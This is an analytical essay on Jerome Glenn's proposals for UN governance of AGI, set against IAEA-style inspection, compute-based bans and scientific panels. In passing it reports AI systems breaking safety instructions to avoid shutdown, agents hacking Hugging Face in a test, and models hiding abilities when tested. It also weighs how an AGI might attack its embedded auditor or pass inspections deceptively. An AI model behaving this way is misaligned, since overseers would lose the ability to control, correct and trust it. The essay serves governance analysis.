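# Jerome Glenn's proposals for governing AGI, compared with other international schemes

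## What Glenn proposes and how he arrived at it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that would match or exceed people across most cognitive tasks. Several companies are trying to build it, and no international regime exists specifically to govern it. Jerome Glenn, an American futurist, wants the United Nations to govern it. He asks for a special session of the General Assembly on AGI to consider an observatory to track AGI research, a certification system, a framework convention (a treaty that sets shared aims and leaves detailed duties to later protocols) and a study of whether the UN could have an AGI agency.

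Other people propose governing AGI through a body modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate science, or CERN, the physics laboratory run jointly by a group of mostly European states. Governments have also held several AI summits, beginning at Bletchley Park in England in 2023.

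Glenn co-founded the Millennium Project, a think tank in Washington, in 1996 and still heads it. It does much of its work through more than 70 "nodes", which are groups of institutions and individuals around the world. The Millennium Project (2026) says over 4,500 experts have taken part in its research. In *SFF Org funding long form*, an application to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, Glenn (2021) asked for about $1.08 million to study how the world might govern AGI. He wrote that the think tank had run on $50,000 the previous year, with volunteers for staff.

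### Three kinds of AI and a deadline

Glenn complains that people discuss "AI" as if it were one thing, and he divides it into three types. Artificial narrow intelligence (ANI) covers tools with limited purposes, such as software that diagnoses cancer or drives a car, and he includes today's generative AI in this category. His definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI) is more demanding than the usual one because the system must also be able to edit its own code and act autonomously to solve new problems. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) would set its own goals, outside human control and beyond human understanding.

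Glenn argues for acting early because ASI will most likely grow out of AGI, and nobody will be able to steer ASI once it exists. People's last chance to shape it is therefore to set what he calls the initial conditions of AGI, which include its values, how it is audited, and whether a person can switch it off. Rules for these conditions need international agreement, which takes years to reach.

In *Why AGI Should be the World's Top Priority*, Glenn explains this by comparing AI development to raising a child, with ANI as the child, AGI as the teenager and ASI as the adult. Parents decide what a small child wears and eats and when it sleeps. They have some control over a teenager and none over an adult, so parents who want their child to become a good adult pay attention to the transition from childhood to adolescence.

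The comparison only helps if AGI has an adolescence, meaning a period before ASI arrives. In *Artificial General Intelligence Issues and Opportunities*, a paper he wrote for the European Commission in early 2023, Glenn allowed that ASI might follow AGI almost immediately, after years, or never. If it follows almost immediately, the outcome depends on what developers did beforehand, and a regulator that monitors AGI in use has very little to do. Glenn also hedged on how much the initial conditions matter, writing that they "will determine or at least influence" how ASI treats people.

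Glenn sees the matter as urgent because of competition. A company may believe it has a moral duty to reach AGI first because it trusts itself more than its rivals. If its rivals believe the same of themselves, they all have a reason to hurry and may cut corners. Glenn thinks military programmes face the same temptation. He adds that earlier dangerous technologies caused trouble mainly through human misuse, whereas regulators of AGI would also have to deal with what the system does on its own.

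In the Commission paper, Glenn estimated that a treaty and a governance system might take ten, twenty or more years. He noted that some experts expected AGI within ten to twenty years, which left a chance of finishing in time. He also answered people who feared that early rules would stifle research by saying that the rules could not take effect for a decade anyway. A year later, the Millennium Project was writing that many experts thought AGI possible in three to five years. On those estimates, the treaty would come after AGI, although it was meant to come before. Glenn (2025) responds in a set of slides, *AGI Governance and the United Nations*, by asking for everything within three years, and quotes the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton: "This may be impossible… but we have to try".

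### Seven models

The Commission paper also contains Glenn's first published verdicts on how the world might organise all this. He considered seven models.

1. An agency like the IAEA or the World Trade Organization (WTO), with enforcement powers. This is the easiest to understand but "likely to be too static to manage AGI".
2. A scientific panel like the IPCC, alongside treaties. That approach has not led to a governance system for climate change.
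3. A worldwide online information system, working in real time. It would help people choose an AGI, but Glenn saw no proof that information alone could govern one.
4. Coordinating committees that lean on national sanctions, court rulings and insurance premiums. Developers would have too many ways round the standards.
5. Audits and licences based on standards from the UN or from technical bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization. These would affect what people buy, but all countries would have to ratify an agreement.
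6. A division of the work among existing bodies, such as the WTO and the UN's telecommunications agency. Some of this will probably happen and it would not cover every AGI.
7. A decentralised "TransInstitution", Glenn's word for a body that governments, companies, NGOs, universities and international organisations run together. He thought it could be the most effective and would be the hardest to establish, because the concept is new.

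Each verdict is a sentence or two long, with little argument behind it. The verdicts make more sense alongside three conditions that Glenn set elsewhere in the paper. A governance system has to keep pace with AGI or anticipate it, be enforceable everywhere, and exist before AGI does. An IAEA-like body fails the first condition in his view, and the information system and the committees fail the second. The TransInstitution looks weakest on the third because inventing a new kind of institution takes time, though he does not say so. Glenn acknowledged that each condition seemed unfeasible and that "taken together, it seems impossible". He compared the task with human flight and the moon landing, which people had also thought impossible.

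### The three-phase study

To get further, he needed other people's judgement. In Phase 1 of its study, the Millennium Project put 22 questions to 55 "AGI experts and thought leaders", with money from the Future of Life Institute and the Dubai Future Foundation. The Millennium Project's *Transition from Artificial Narrow (ANI) to Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Governance* (2023) lists Hinton, Demis Hassabis of DeepMind, Yann LeCun of Meta and the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky among them, and leaves six anonymous.

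The 2026 press release for the finished study describes "interviews with 55 leading AI thinkers", which overstates the number of interviews. According to The Millennium Project's *International Governance Issues of the Transition from Artificial Narrow Intelligence* (2023), the team interviewed some of the 55, received written answers from others and took the views of the rest from statements online. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, is listed as "via YouTube and OpenAI Blog". Respondents chose which questions to answer. Four of the 55 had also been on the steering committee that Glenn named in his 2021 application, among them Ben Goertzel, whose company SingularityNET is later used as the example for one of the governance models. Phase 1 is therefore a good collection of opinions, but it can't show how common each opinion is among experts.

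Phase 2 was a Real-Time Delphi, an online survey in which participants can read each other's comments and revise their own answers until it closes. It ran from 15 November to 31 December 2023. The Millennium Project's *Requirements for Global Governance of Artificial General Intelligence* (2024) reports that 338 people from 65 countries signed in and 229 answered at least one question. Of those who stated a gender, 76% were men. Participants scored 41 possible requirements for AGI governance and then rated five governance models for effectiveness.

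| Model | Very high or high | Low or very low | Published share rating it very high or high |
|---|---|---|---|
| TransInstitution working with a system of narrow AIs | 90 of 179 | 35 | 51% |
| UN AGI agency, with some functions at other UN bodies and the WTO | 85 of 184 | 45 | 47% |
| Decentralised AGI that no one owns | 84 of 187 | 46 | 45% |
| The most powerful AI chips in a few centres under international supervision | 75 of 180 | 64 | 42% |
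| UN AI agency with one division for ANI and one for AGI | 78 of 190 | 49 | 41% |

Glenn's favourite, the TransInstitution, scored slightly higher than the UN agency, but the gap is too small to rank one above the other. The raw counts give 50.3% for the TransInstitution and 46.2% for the UN agency; the published 51% and 47% come from adding percentages after rounding. With about 180 answers, each share would have a margin of error of around 7 points (1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 180) ≈ 0.073) even in a random sample. This sample was not random, because the Millennium Project's nodes and contacts recruited the panel and people chose whether to take part. Participants could also read one another's comments while answering. Mindplex's *UN General Assembly President Requested to Convene Special Session* nonetheless reported that the study had rated a hybrid of many stakeholders and AI "the most likely"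 to work.

About 36% of those who rated the chip centres expected them to do badly, compared with 20% for the TransInstitution, so the chip centres met more resistance, at least within this group. One objection was that anyone with a good gaming computer can already develop AI. Another was that companies and governments would never hand over what they had built.

The comments on the UN agency were harsher than its second-place ranking suggests. Several participants called the existing institutions slow or bureaucratic. One pointed out that international bodies had struggled to police landmines and nuclear proliferation, even though inspectors can check for both in person.

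Later publications give inconsistent figures for how many people took part. Glenn's essay on AGI as a top priority mentions 299 people from 47 countries. The Millennium Project's *Global Governance of the Transition to Artificial General Intelligence* reports that 335 people from 65 countries assessed the proposals, which must include about a hundred who signed in and answered nothing. Even the original report is off by four, since it counts 113 people who looked without answering, but 338 minus 229 is 109. None of this changes the ratings, which come from the 179 to 190 people who rated each model.

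Phase 3 consists of five scenarios for AGI governance up to 2035, which the Millennium Project released with the complete study on 15 August 2026. Glenn, Goertzel, Mariana Todorova, David Wood and Jose Cordeiro each wrote one. In 2021 Glenn had planned to write three scenarios for every model, one in which it succeeds, one with mixed results and one in which people lose control, and then to send the unresolved questions to a second Delphi. That would have partly tested the models, because someone would have had to describe how each one fails. The five published scenarios can illustrate success and failure, but they do not test every model in the same way. The evidence that any of the models would work is still mostly the 2023 ratings.

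### The panel of 2025

The study did give Glenn an audience in the Council of Presidents of the United Nations General Assembly (UNCPGA), an association of the Assembly's former presidents. David Wood likens it to the House of Lords in *Governance of the transition to AGI*, on his blog dw2 (2025). The Peninsula's *UNCPGA expresses concern over increasing global conflicts* (2024) reports that the Council met in Seoul in 2024 under Han Seung-soo, its sixth meeting since its revival two years earlier. The Council's Seoul Declaration called for a panel of AGI experts to give the General Assembly a framework to consider, and the Council asked Glenn to form and chair such a panel.

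He assembled a strong panel. Yoshua Bengio is one of the most prominent scientists in AI, Stuart Russell wrote the field's leading textbook, and Jaan Tallinn is associated with the Future of Life Institute. The other members were Lan Xue from China, Renan Araujo from Brazil, Joon Ho Kwak from South Korea, José Villalobos from Costa Rica and Todorova from Bulgaria. Bengio, Russell and Tallinn had been among the 55 people who contributed to Phase 1, and Todorova chairs the Millennium Project's Bulgarian node. Russell had shortened his estimate of when AGI could arrive. In Phase 1 he thought the missing ideas would take at least a decade to emerge and perhaps another to work at scale, but the panel stated that all its members believed AGI possible within this decade.

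The panel reported to the Council in Bratislava in April 2025 and published the following month. UNCPGA's *Gobernanza de la Transición hacia la Inteligencia Artificial General (IAG)* (2025), the Spanish edition, opens with the dangers, from irreversible loss of control and new weapons of mass destruction to a concentration of power in a few countries or firms. The panel then put four items on the agenda for a General Assembly session:

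- A Global AGI Observatory would track research and development and give member states early warning. It would draw on the UN's own scientific panel.
- An international system of best practices and certification would check that an AGI is secure, under control, not deceptive and in line with human values.
- A UN Framework Convention on AGI would define tiers of risk and match each to a response, from standards and licences up to joint research facilities for the riskiest systems. It would also set red lines or "tripwires" for development.
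- A feasibility study, preferably a fast one, would look into a UN agency for AGI.

These are more topics for negotiation than designs, since the panel did not go into budgets, voting rules or penalties. The call for a special session was also not entirely an independent finding, because the terms of reference already described such a session as probably the fastest and cheapest way to start a global dialogue.

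Some newspapers mistook the report for a UN statement. NDTV's *UN Sounds Alarm On AI Nearing Human-Like Intelligence 'AGI', Urges Action* began "The United Nations has warned about human-level artificial intelligence", and Oneindia's *UN Flags Risks Of Advancing Human-Like AI, Calls For Urgent Action* made the same mistake. The Council's name makes the confusion easy, but the Council advises the UN and cannot bind it. Fair Observer's *The UN's New AI Panel* describes it as a nonprofit, and the experts served in their personal capacities. They submitted the report to the President of the General Assembly, as The Millennium Project's *High-Level AGI Expert Panel makes recommendations for the United Nations* (2025) announced, but this does not commit any member state to it. The UN's official scientific panel on AI is a different body, which the General Assembly created that August.

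### Back to an agency

In 2023 Glenn called an IAEA-like agency too static. Two years later his panel asked for a study of a UN agency and mentioned the IAEA as the model people had suggested. This is less of a reversal than it looks, because the Commission paper had already included a UN "International AGI Agency" in its most hopeful scenario, and several of the Delphi questions presupposed such an agency, asking participants what it should certify and how. Glenn had rejected a copy of the nuclear inspectorate, and he still does, writing that "Uranium cannot re-write its own atomic code" and that it is not smarter than the people who handle it. He now speaks of "a UN multi-stakeholder AGI agency", which sounds like an attempt to fit the TransInstitution inside the UN. His audience may also have influenced the change, since former presidents of the General Assembly know what a UN agency is,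 while no TransInstitution exists yet.

Glenn still has to answer his old objection, however. In the hopeful scenario, the agency keeps up with AGI only because it has its own AGI to help. Outside the scenario, he proposes continuous auditing by software inside every AGI, but only 29% of participants in his own Delphi gave that a 9 or 10 out of 10, the lowest score of the seven design features on the list. Learning from the verification of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons treaties came last on a separate list, with 28%, yet the Millennium Project put it at the top of its recommendations for the UN. The 2025 panel left continuous auditing out of its four items and conceded only that AGI is far more complex than nuclear energy.

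Glenn also seems unlikely to regard the feasibility study as an open question. In his November 2025 slides, he urges people to write to their governments asking for a General Assembly session "leading to an International AGI Agency".

### Where AGI begins

All four recommendations are about AGI, so they depend on how it is defined, and definitions have never agreed. METR's *AGI* reprints one from 1997 that covers systems usable in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations that would otherwise need human intelligence. The 2025 panel used two definitions in the same document. The body of its report defines AGI as AI that equals or surpasses human performance in most cognitive tasks, while the terms of reference add that it must be able to edit its own code and act autonomously. A certifier would need to know which of the panel's definitions applied, because a system could meet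 the one in the body but not the one in the terms of reference.

Participants in the Delphi anticipated this problem. The model with separate UN divisions for ANI and AGI came last of the five. One participant objected that telling the two apart in real life "will be very complicated" and would cause tensions and conflicts. Others expected turf wars between the divisions, or thought the distinction would stop mattering once AGI existed. Still, 49% gave a 9 or 10 to keeping AGI governance clearly distinct from ANI governance, though it is easier to agree that there should be a distinction than to agree on where to draw it.

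Glenn has changed where he draws the line between narrow AI (ANI) and AGI. The Commission paper described an ANI application as having "a single specific purpose" and put systems that do many things, such as ChatGPT, in a grey area. By 2024 he counted generative AI in general as narrow. His May 2026 slides for the Council of Presidents, *Artificial General Intelligence* (Glenn, 2026), divide AGI into three stages. Early AGI equals or surpasses human intelligence in diverse cognitive tasks, and "some say we have achieved AGI" in that sense. Mid AGI can rewrite its own code and improve itself recursively. He thinks it could arrive in two to five years and that, without regulation, people might be unable to turn it off. Later AGI is the transition to ASI.

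A critic could call this moving the deadline. If governments had to act before AGI, and early AGI is here, they have missed it. Glenn could reasonably reply that his mid AGI is close to what he always meant by AGI, and that self-rewriting was always the step he feared. But the start of self-rewriting is no easier to pinpoint than the arrival of AGI. His panel observed that companies already use their most powerful models to drive AI research, and it is not obvious when a model that helps build its successor has begun to rewrite itself.

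Glenn seems to be loosening the boundary between AI and AGI in practice. The 2026 slides list a treaty on "AI and AGI" and a feasibility study for an "AI/AGI Agency" among the next steps. If one agency covered both, mislabeling a system would do less damage, although a single agency with two divisions is the arrangement that participants in his Delphi study liked least. The tripwires in the proposed convention may be a better solution. Negotiators could avoid defining AGI by attaching duties to particular abilities, such as acquiring resources without human involvement. They would still have to agree on how to test for each ability and who runs the test.

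## An inspection agency on the nuclear model

The IAEA, founded in 1957, checks that countries do not divert civilian nuclear material into bombs. A country that joins the Non-Proliferation Treaty as a non-nuclear state signs a safeguards agreement and declares all its nuclear material and the sites that hold it. Inspectors check the declaration by taking a site's opening stock, adding what came in, subtracting what went out and comparing the result with what they can measure. A plant that began the year with 100 kg of plutonium, received 20 kg and shipped 30 kg should have 90 kg left. The agency treats 8 kg of plutonium as a significant quantity because a country might be able to make a bomb with that much. It uses seals and cameras to monitor the material between visits.

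If the agency's board finds that a country has broken its agreement, it reports the country to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions. Countries accept this partly because they get help with nuclear power and medicine in return. According to the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI's *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), 182 states have signed comprehensive agreements of this kind. The five states the treaty recognises as nuclear powers have not, and they choose which of their civilian sites to open to inspectors. An AI agency that copied this arrangement would apply its strictest inspections to the countries with the least advanced AI.

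### Calls for an "IAEA for AI"

The best-known proposal came from OpenAI's Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever in 2023. They wanted an authority for superintelligence that could "inspect systems, require audits, test for compliance with safety standards" and restrict deployment. *International AI Institutions*, a literature review of 49 proposals for new AI bodies, includes theirs and some much more drastic ones. Turchin and colleagues described an agency "functionally equivalent to a world government", and Nindler proposed letting the Security Council back a safety treaty with force in extreme cases. The Elders, a group of former world leaders, asked for an International AI Safety Agency under a treaty.

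Altman repeated the idea at the AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026, where he said the world may need "something like an IAEA" (Outlook India, *AI Impact Summit 2026*, 2026). In September, Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, and Ahmet Üzümcü, who used to run the chemical weapons inspectorate, argued in *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI* (2026) that the world had governed nuclear weapons and infectious diseases and must now do the same for AI. That month Ivonne A-Baki, a candidate for UN Secretary-General, also called for rules like those for nuclear weapons, and said the United States and China would have to agree on them (Lrytas, *Kandidatė į JT vadoves*, 2026).

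Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, was seeking the same UN post as A-Baki, according to Steiner's *Von Wien nach New York?* (2026), but is less keen. He doubts that anyone can govern what is happening in Russia, China and the United States as if it were one thing. In RIA Novosti's *Гросси выступил против глобального контроля над искусственным интеллектом* (2026), he favours some common criteria and minimum guarantees worked out with the leading companies, as his agency does with the Russian nuclear firm Rosatom. According to Constantin's *AI’s biggest rivals converge on AI regulation* (2026), Altman, Demis Hassabis and Anthropic's Dario Amodei each published a plan in 2026, and all three wanted independent testing and a body led by the United States. Glenn wants a UN agency, so the three executives' support for international oversight does not amount to support for his scheme.

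### Glenn's chain of approval

In Glenn's version, national regulators do most of the work and the UN checks the regulators. The Millennium Project set out the steps in its Delphi report:

1. The developer proves in an initial audit that the system is safe and aligned with recognised values, such as those of UNESCO and the OECD. Auditors also examine the training material.
2. A national body licenses the system. Authorised third parties can later carry out unscheduled inspections.
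3. A UN agency certifies the national licensing procedure.
4. Software embedded in the AGI keeps auditing it and connects it to the national regulator and the UN agency. If the system does something unexpected, built-in software pauses it and triggers an evaluation.

The third step is ambiguous. In most of the text, the UN certifies a country's procedure, but one requirement refers to "UN certification of a national license". Certifying licences would be a much bigger job, because the UN would become a second reviewer of every AGI in the world instead of reviewing each country's regulator from time to time.

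Participants in the Delphi scored possible requirements out of 10. These are the shares who gave some of the main ones a 9 or 10:

| Requirement | Scored 9 or 10 |
|---|---|
| No AGI can disable its own off-switch or another AGI's, or prevent human intervention | 75% |
| Proof that the system shuts down automatically if it breaks the rules | 65% |
| The AGI respects Asimov's three laws of robotics | 60% |
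| The developer proves safety before UN certification | 57% |
| Unscheduled inspections by authorised third parties | 47% |
| Self-improvement and self-replication under human supervision | 41% |
| Random access to AGI code for the UN agency | 40% |
| Power to intercept chips and electricity for serious repeat offenders | 38% |
| UN governance software in every AGI, with updates like those for antivirus software | 33% |

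These percentages exclude scores of 8, so the 33% for UN software does not mean that the other 67% opposed it. Still, participants were more enthusiastic about rules for what an AGI may do than about the powers an agency would need to enforce them. Three quarters gave top marks to an off-switch that an AGI cannot disable, while only 40% gave them to letting the UN look at the code.

The score for Isaac Asimov's laws is a bit odd. Asimov invented them for stories, many of which are about how the laws go wrong. A robot must not harm people or let them come to harm, must obey orders unless they conflict with the first law, and must protect itself unless this conflicts with either of the other laws. It is hard to see how an auditor would test for any of this, but the Millennium Project included the laws in its recommendations for developers.

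One participant compared the embedded software to the governor that stops an engine from running out of control. But an engine cannot rebuild its governor, whereas AGI as Glenn defines it can edit its own code, possibly including the part that audits it. Engineers could put the auditor on separate hardware, but they would still have to assume that the system might attack it. According to Aguirre (2026), in *Statement*, AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, during a test run by OpenAI in the summer of 2026. Another participant objected that embedded software does little about bad actors, who would not install it.

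The questions about certification and rules were also limited to nonmilitary systems. Yet 66% of participants rated an agency's ability to deter dangerous AGI arms races at 9 or 10, and one of them asked how a civilian agency would control military AGI. The IAEA handles a similar problem by tracking all the nuclear material in a non-nuclear state, so that the state cannot move some from a power programme into a weapon. Glenn's chain has no equivalent, so a government could license a model for civilian use and give its army a copy.

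### Values or chips

Among proposals from AI safety researchers, the one closest to Glenn's is by Robert Trager and colleagues (2023). They would have an International AI Organization certify whole jurisdictions, while each state regulates its own developers. *International AI Institutions* explains that this would help companies protect their secrets because no international inspector would need to monitor them directly. States would put up trade barriers against uncertified jurisdictions and against jurisdictions whose supply chains include AI from uncertified ones.

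Those trade barriers give countries a reason to comply, which Glenn's chain mostly lacks. He would cut off chips and electricity to serious repeat offenders, but he does not say what happens to a country whose licensing procedure fails. Trager's method has a precedent in aviation. The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI notes that a plane from New York can land in Geneva without a new safety audit because countries restrict market access to enforce shared standards.

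Many other AI safety proposals start with compute, the specialised chips and processing power that developers use to train and run AI models. PauseAI, a campaign group, wants an international agency to approve every training run above a certain size. The regulator can measure the size of a run before training starts, when nobody yet knows what the model will be able to do. Glenn would use controls on chips only as a punishment. His regulators would first have to decide whether a system counts as AGI, and his own definition of AGI has shifted.

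The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded, took the compute approach furthest in its 2025 draft agreement to prevent the premature creation of superintelligence. The United States and China would lead a coalition that bans training runs of more than 10^24 operations. Outside estimates put the training of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, at about 2 × 10^25 operations, or twenty times the limit. Owners of any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips would have to move it to a monitored facility.

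An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second, and developers typically get perhaps 40% of that in practice. Sixteen of them would therefore need 10^24 ÷ (16 × 0.4 × 10^15) ≈ 1.6 × 10^8 seconds, or about five years, to reach the banned level, so someone with a small hidden cluster could not get there quickly. But if researchers find ways to do more with less compute, a model below that level could become dangerous, so MIRI would also ban research that leads towards superintelligence. That rule would be much more intrusive than counting chips, and harder to check.

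ControlAI, another campaign group, combines both approaches in *A Narrow Path* (2024). The plan would prohibit superintelligence for 20 years and license powerful models below that level, using compute as a rough measure of capability. It would also ban particular abilities, such as breaking out of a controlled environment. Andrea Miotti, who leads the group, repeated the call for a prohibition in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (Miotti, 2026). The same day, Senator Bernie Sanders unveiled a US bill that would ban superintelligence permanently, according to *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026).

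OpenAI has since suggested a third kind of trigger. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman want the labs to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, with safeguards before each step up. Such limits would be tied more directly to ability than a chip count is, but a regulator can only measure a model's ability once the model exists.

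Checking on chips is also easier than checking on values, though nobody has a complete system for either. Yonadav Shavit (2023) proposed a method in which the chips would save occasional snapshots of the model during training, the developer would hand over a record of the run, and an inspector would repeat short stretches to check whether one snapshot led to the next. The inspector could then confirm how large the run was and whether it followed the declared recipe. Mauricio Baker and colleagues (2025) identified six largely independent ways for states to check on large-scale AI, including security features in the chips, separate monitoring devices and whistleblower programmes. They concluded that these could eventually work but still needed serious research. An inspector could not use any of these methods to determine whether the finished model has good values, which Glenn wants the developer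 to prove.

The larger disagreement is about whether to allow AGI before anyone can show it is safe. Glenn expects AGI to arrive and wants it licensed. The Future of Life Institute, which helped pay for his study, now wants licences before development as well as before release. Its president, Aguirre, also demands a halt to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, while Glenn's scheme would allow it under human supervision.

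### Wood's change of mind

David Wood has moved from one side of this disagreement towards the other. He helped write the questions for Phase 1 of Glenn's study and conducted some of the interviews. In August 2025 he reviewed Glenn's book warmly in *The biggest blockages to successful governance of advanced AI* (dw2, 2025). He wrote there that he now thought it more important to pause work on any AI that could lead to self-improving AGI than to work out how to govern AGI as it arrives. The pause would last until the world could be highly confident that the AGI it then built would be beneficial.

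Wood's ballpark estimate of the chance of a pause was two in three. One commenter put it at one in a hundred, and others called a pause impossible. Wood replied that powerful companies in China and the United States comply when governments insist, and that small labs are unlikely to have enough compute to build AGI first. He also argued that fear of nuclear winter had changed attitudes in Washington and Moscow in the 1980s.

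However, a pause would still face the problems of Glenn's scheme. Wood wants independent monitors, tamperproof remote shutdown and controls on large clusters of chips, so he needs many of the same mechanisms. He also needs to define what people must stop building. When a reader objected that the line between better AI and AGI is hard to draw, Wood replied that people do not give up every time they meet a hard problem, and recommended *A Narrow Path* as a starting point. A pause does leave more room for error, because a mistake about a system that nobody has built yet is easier to correct.

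### What inspectors could prove

Critics of the nuclear analogy point out that inspectors cannot count software as they can uranium. The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI noted that nuclear energy depends on specific materials, and that states control much of these materials and the infrastructure. Nuclear weapons are also expensive to build and difficult to hide, and the body expected AI weapons to be less expensive and easier to hide. Glenn agrees that uranium is simpler, and concludes that an AGI agency must do more than the IAEA does. But a wider mandate does not help if inspectors cannot tell a safe system from one that only appears safe during inspection.

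Stewart, one of the critics in *International AI Institutions*, thinks AI regulators could learn more from a different part of the IAEA's work. The agency sends advisory missions to assess whether regulators are ready in countries that want nuclear programmes. Similar missions would suit the third step of Glenn's chain, since an expert can judge whether a regulator is competent and independent without being able to interpret an AGI's internal workings.

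The first step is harder to defend. One Delphi participant could not see what would count as "proof" of alignment, given that we have no way to establish it between people. Another thought provable AGI "a fantasy", and argued that outsiders can judge what a system does but not what it means by its ideas. If regulators took the requirement literally, no developer could meet it today, and Glenn's licensing system would amount to a ban similar to MIRI's proposed halt. If regulators accepted good test results instead, licensing would be only as strict as the tests, and a deceptive AGI might pass them.

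A third participant suggested starting with red lines for obviously unacceptable behaviour, such as self-replication or advising terrorists on bioweapons, and requiring developers to prove formally that a system will not cross them. This is a narrower task than proving that a system has good values, and it fits the tripwires that Glenn's panel later proposed. The proof would still be difficult, but it would be clear what the developer had to prove.

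### Enforcement and timing

Some participants doubted the UN because of its record on landmines and nuclear proliferation. The Millennium Project replies that most of the others recognised a shared existential threat, so some form of global governance will be necessary. That explains why people might want an agency but does not show that it would work.

The nuclear record is a better answer, though a mixed one. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, and today nine do. Inspections are only part of the reason, since alliances and the cost of a bomb also mattered. North Korea expelled the inspectors, left the treaty and tested a bomb in 2006. A regime that slows most countries down may be good enough for nuclear weapons. But if Glenn is right that a single uncontrolled AGI could lead to a superintelligence nobody can steer, a regime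 for AGI would have to prevent even one failure like North Korea.

Getting countries to agree would also be difficult. Drexel and Depp, also in *International AI Institutions*, argue that such close oversight might be prohibitively hard to negotiate even if inspections were technically possible. The United States, home to most of the leading developers, rejects any international scheme. One Delphi participant warned that compulsory registration would drive developers to work in secret, and suggested offering early access to the best chips to those who volunteer for monitoring. This might meet less resistance, but it would work only while developers still need those chips.

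Howard objects to the aim itself because he thinks central control over advanced AI would entrench the labs that are already powerful and help malicious actors who are willing to steal models. Glenn hopes that having companies, universities and NGOs help run the agency would keep power from concentrating. But this would give the labs a seat on the body that regulates them, so it does not obviously answer Howard's objection.

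The UN considered an agency in 2024 and decided against one for the time being. António Guterres, the Secretary-General, had said he would welcome an agency and suggested the IAEA as a model, according to ABC News' *UN experts urge United Nations to lay foundations for global governance*. His advisory body concluded that nobody had yet made the case for an agency with verification and enforcement powers, and that member states had little interest in an expensive new organisation. It recommended a small AI office in the UN Secretariat instead.

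Glenn calls this kind of reasoning short-sighted, because an agency would take years to set up and nothing would slow the race in the meantime. The IAEA's history supports him on timing. It adopted its first safeguards document four years after its founding, and it gained stronger powers to look for undeclared activity only in 1997, after inspectors had missed a secret weapons programme in Iraq. The advisory body itself conceded that waiting for a threat to emerge might mean responding too late. It included the prospect of uncontrollable AI systems among the developments that could justify a stronger institution. The Hugging Face attack has made that prospect harder to dismiss than it was in 2024.

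The advisory body and Glenn are closer than the word "premature" suggests. Jaan Tallinn served on the advisory body in 2024 and on Glenn's panel a year later. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy and another member of the advisory body, said the body wanted the possibility of an agency studied, and Glenn's panel asked for the same.

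## A scientific panel and a joint laboratory

Countries that join an inspection agency have to let inspectors in. They give up much less if they agree only to share knowledge, as in the IPCC, or research, as at CERN.

The IPCC, which two UN bodies set up in 1988, reviews published research on climate change and does none of its own. Every six or seven years, hundreds of scientists volunteer to read the studies and write up what they show and how certain it is. Other experts and governments comment on the drafts. Delegates from the member governments then go through the summary for policymakers line by line with the scientists and approve it by consensus. This is slow and lets governments soften the wording, but they cannot easily dispute the science afterwards. *International AI Institutions* gives the IPCC's motto as "policy-relevant and yet policy-neutral, never policy-prescriptive".

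### Two panels on AI

AI has two bodies of roughly this kind, and Bengio leads or helps lead both. The older one produces the International AI Safety Report, which the countries at the Bletchley summit commissioned. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), 29 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD each nominated someone to the report's advisory panel. Over 100 experts contributed to the report, and those experts had final say over its content.

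In the 2026 edition, published in February, Bengio and colleagues found that AI was still improving, especially at mathematics, coding and working autonomously. They warned that models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them, so a dangerous ability might not show up before release. They also discussed loss of control at length. Writing before AI agents hacked Hugging Face in the summer, they judged that existing systems could not yet cause it but were getting better at the relevant skills.

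The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has a wider remit, covering opportunities and social effects as well as risks, but the General Assembly barred it from military AI. The Assembly appointed its 40 members in February 2026 for three years. Guterres said in *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members* that they were chosen from more than 2,600 candidates reviewed by three UN bodies. Minkara, of the UN Information Center in Washington, writes that they come from universities, companies, civil society, governments and international organisations. They represent 37 nationalities, with no more than two members from any country. Bengio's co-chair is Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize.

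The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its *Preliminary Report* on 1 July 2026, and its next annual report is due by May 2027. The panel (2026) found that the United States has 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters and China has 15%. Companies produced 91% of the notable models of 2025. They also design most of the safety tests for their own systems, and government experts mainly see the results the companies choose to share. Nobody has a reliable way to keep control of highly autonomous AI, and in laboratory tests some systems have broken their safety instructions to avoid being shut down.

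Unlike the IPCC, the panel does not need governments to approve its text. Bengio defended this at a United Nations briefing, where he mentioned the political wrangling over IPCC summaries and said that truth gets distorted when people mix it with preferences. Working without that approval also makes the panel quick, and its members wrote the report in about a month and a half. But because no government has agreed to the findings, governments can ignore them more easily than an IPCC summary that their own delegates approved.

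### What Bengio told Glenn

In his May 2026 slides, Glenn relayed a discouraging account from Bengio of the panel's work. The panel had "unfortunately no AGI working group", although one group was looking at misalignment and related safety problems. Most members worried much more about current harms, inequality, human rights, the environment and the concentration of power. Bengio expected the report to mention that AI can deceive people, but not that this could plausibly lead to a loss of control. He said the resistance came both from members with industry ties and from ordinary academics.

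The report turned out bolder than that. Loss of control is the first risk in its chapter on AI agents. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI writes that the danger "grows significantly" as systems gain autonomy and that current oversight cannot manage it. The panel adds that developers reportedly use AI to write 75% of their new code, and that the resulting feedback loop makes loss of control more likely. Perhaps Bengio won the argument in the last few weeks, or perhaps the dispute on Glenn's slide was still going on. Ressa said at the briefing that the most contested findings had needed the most evidence and negotiation.

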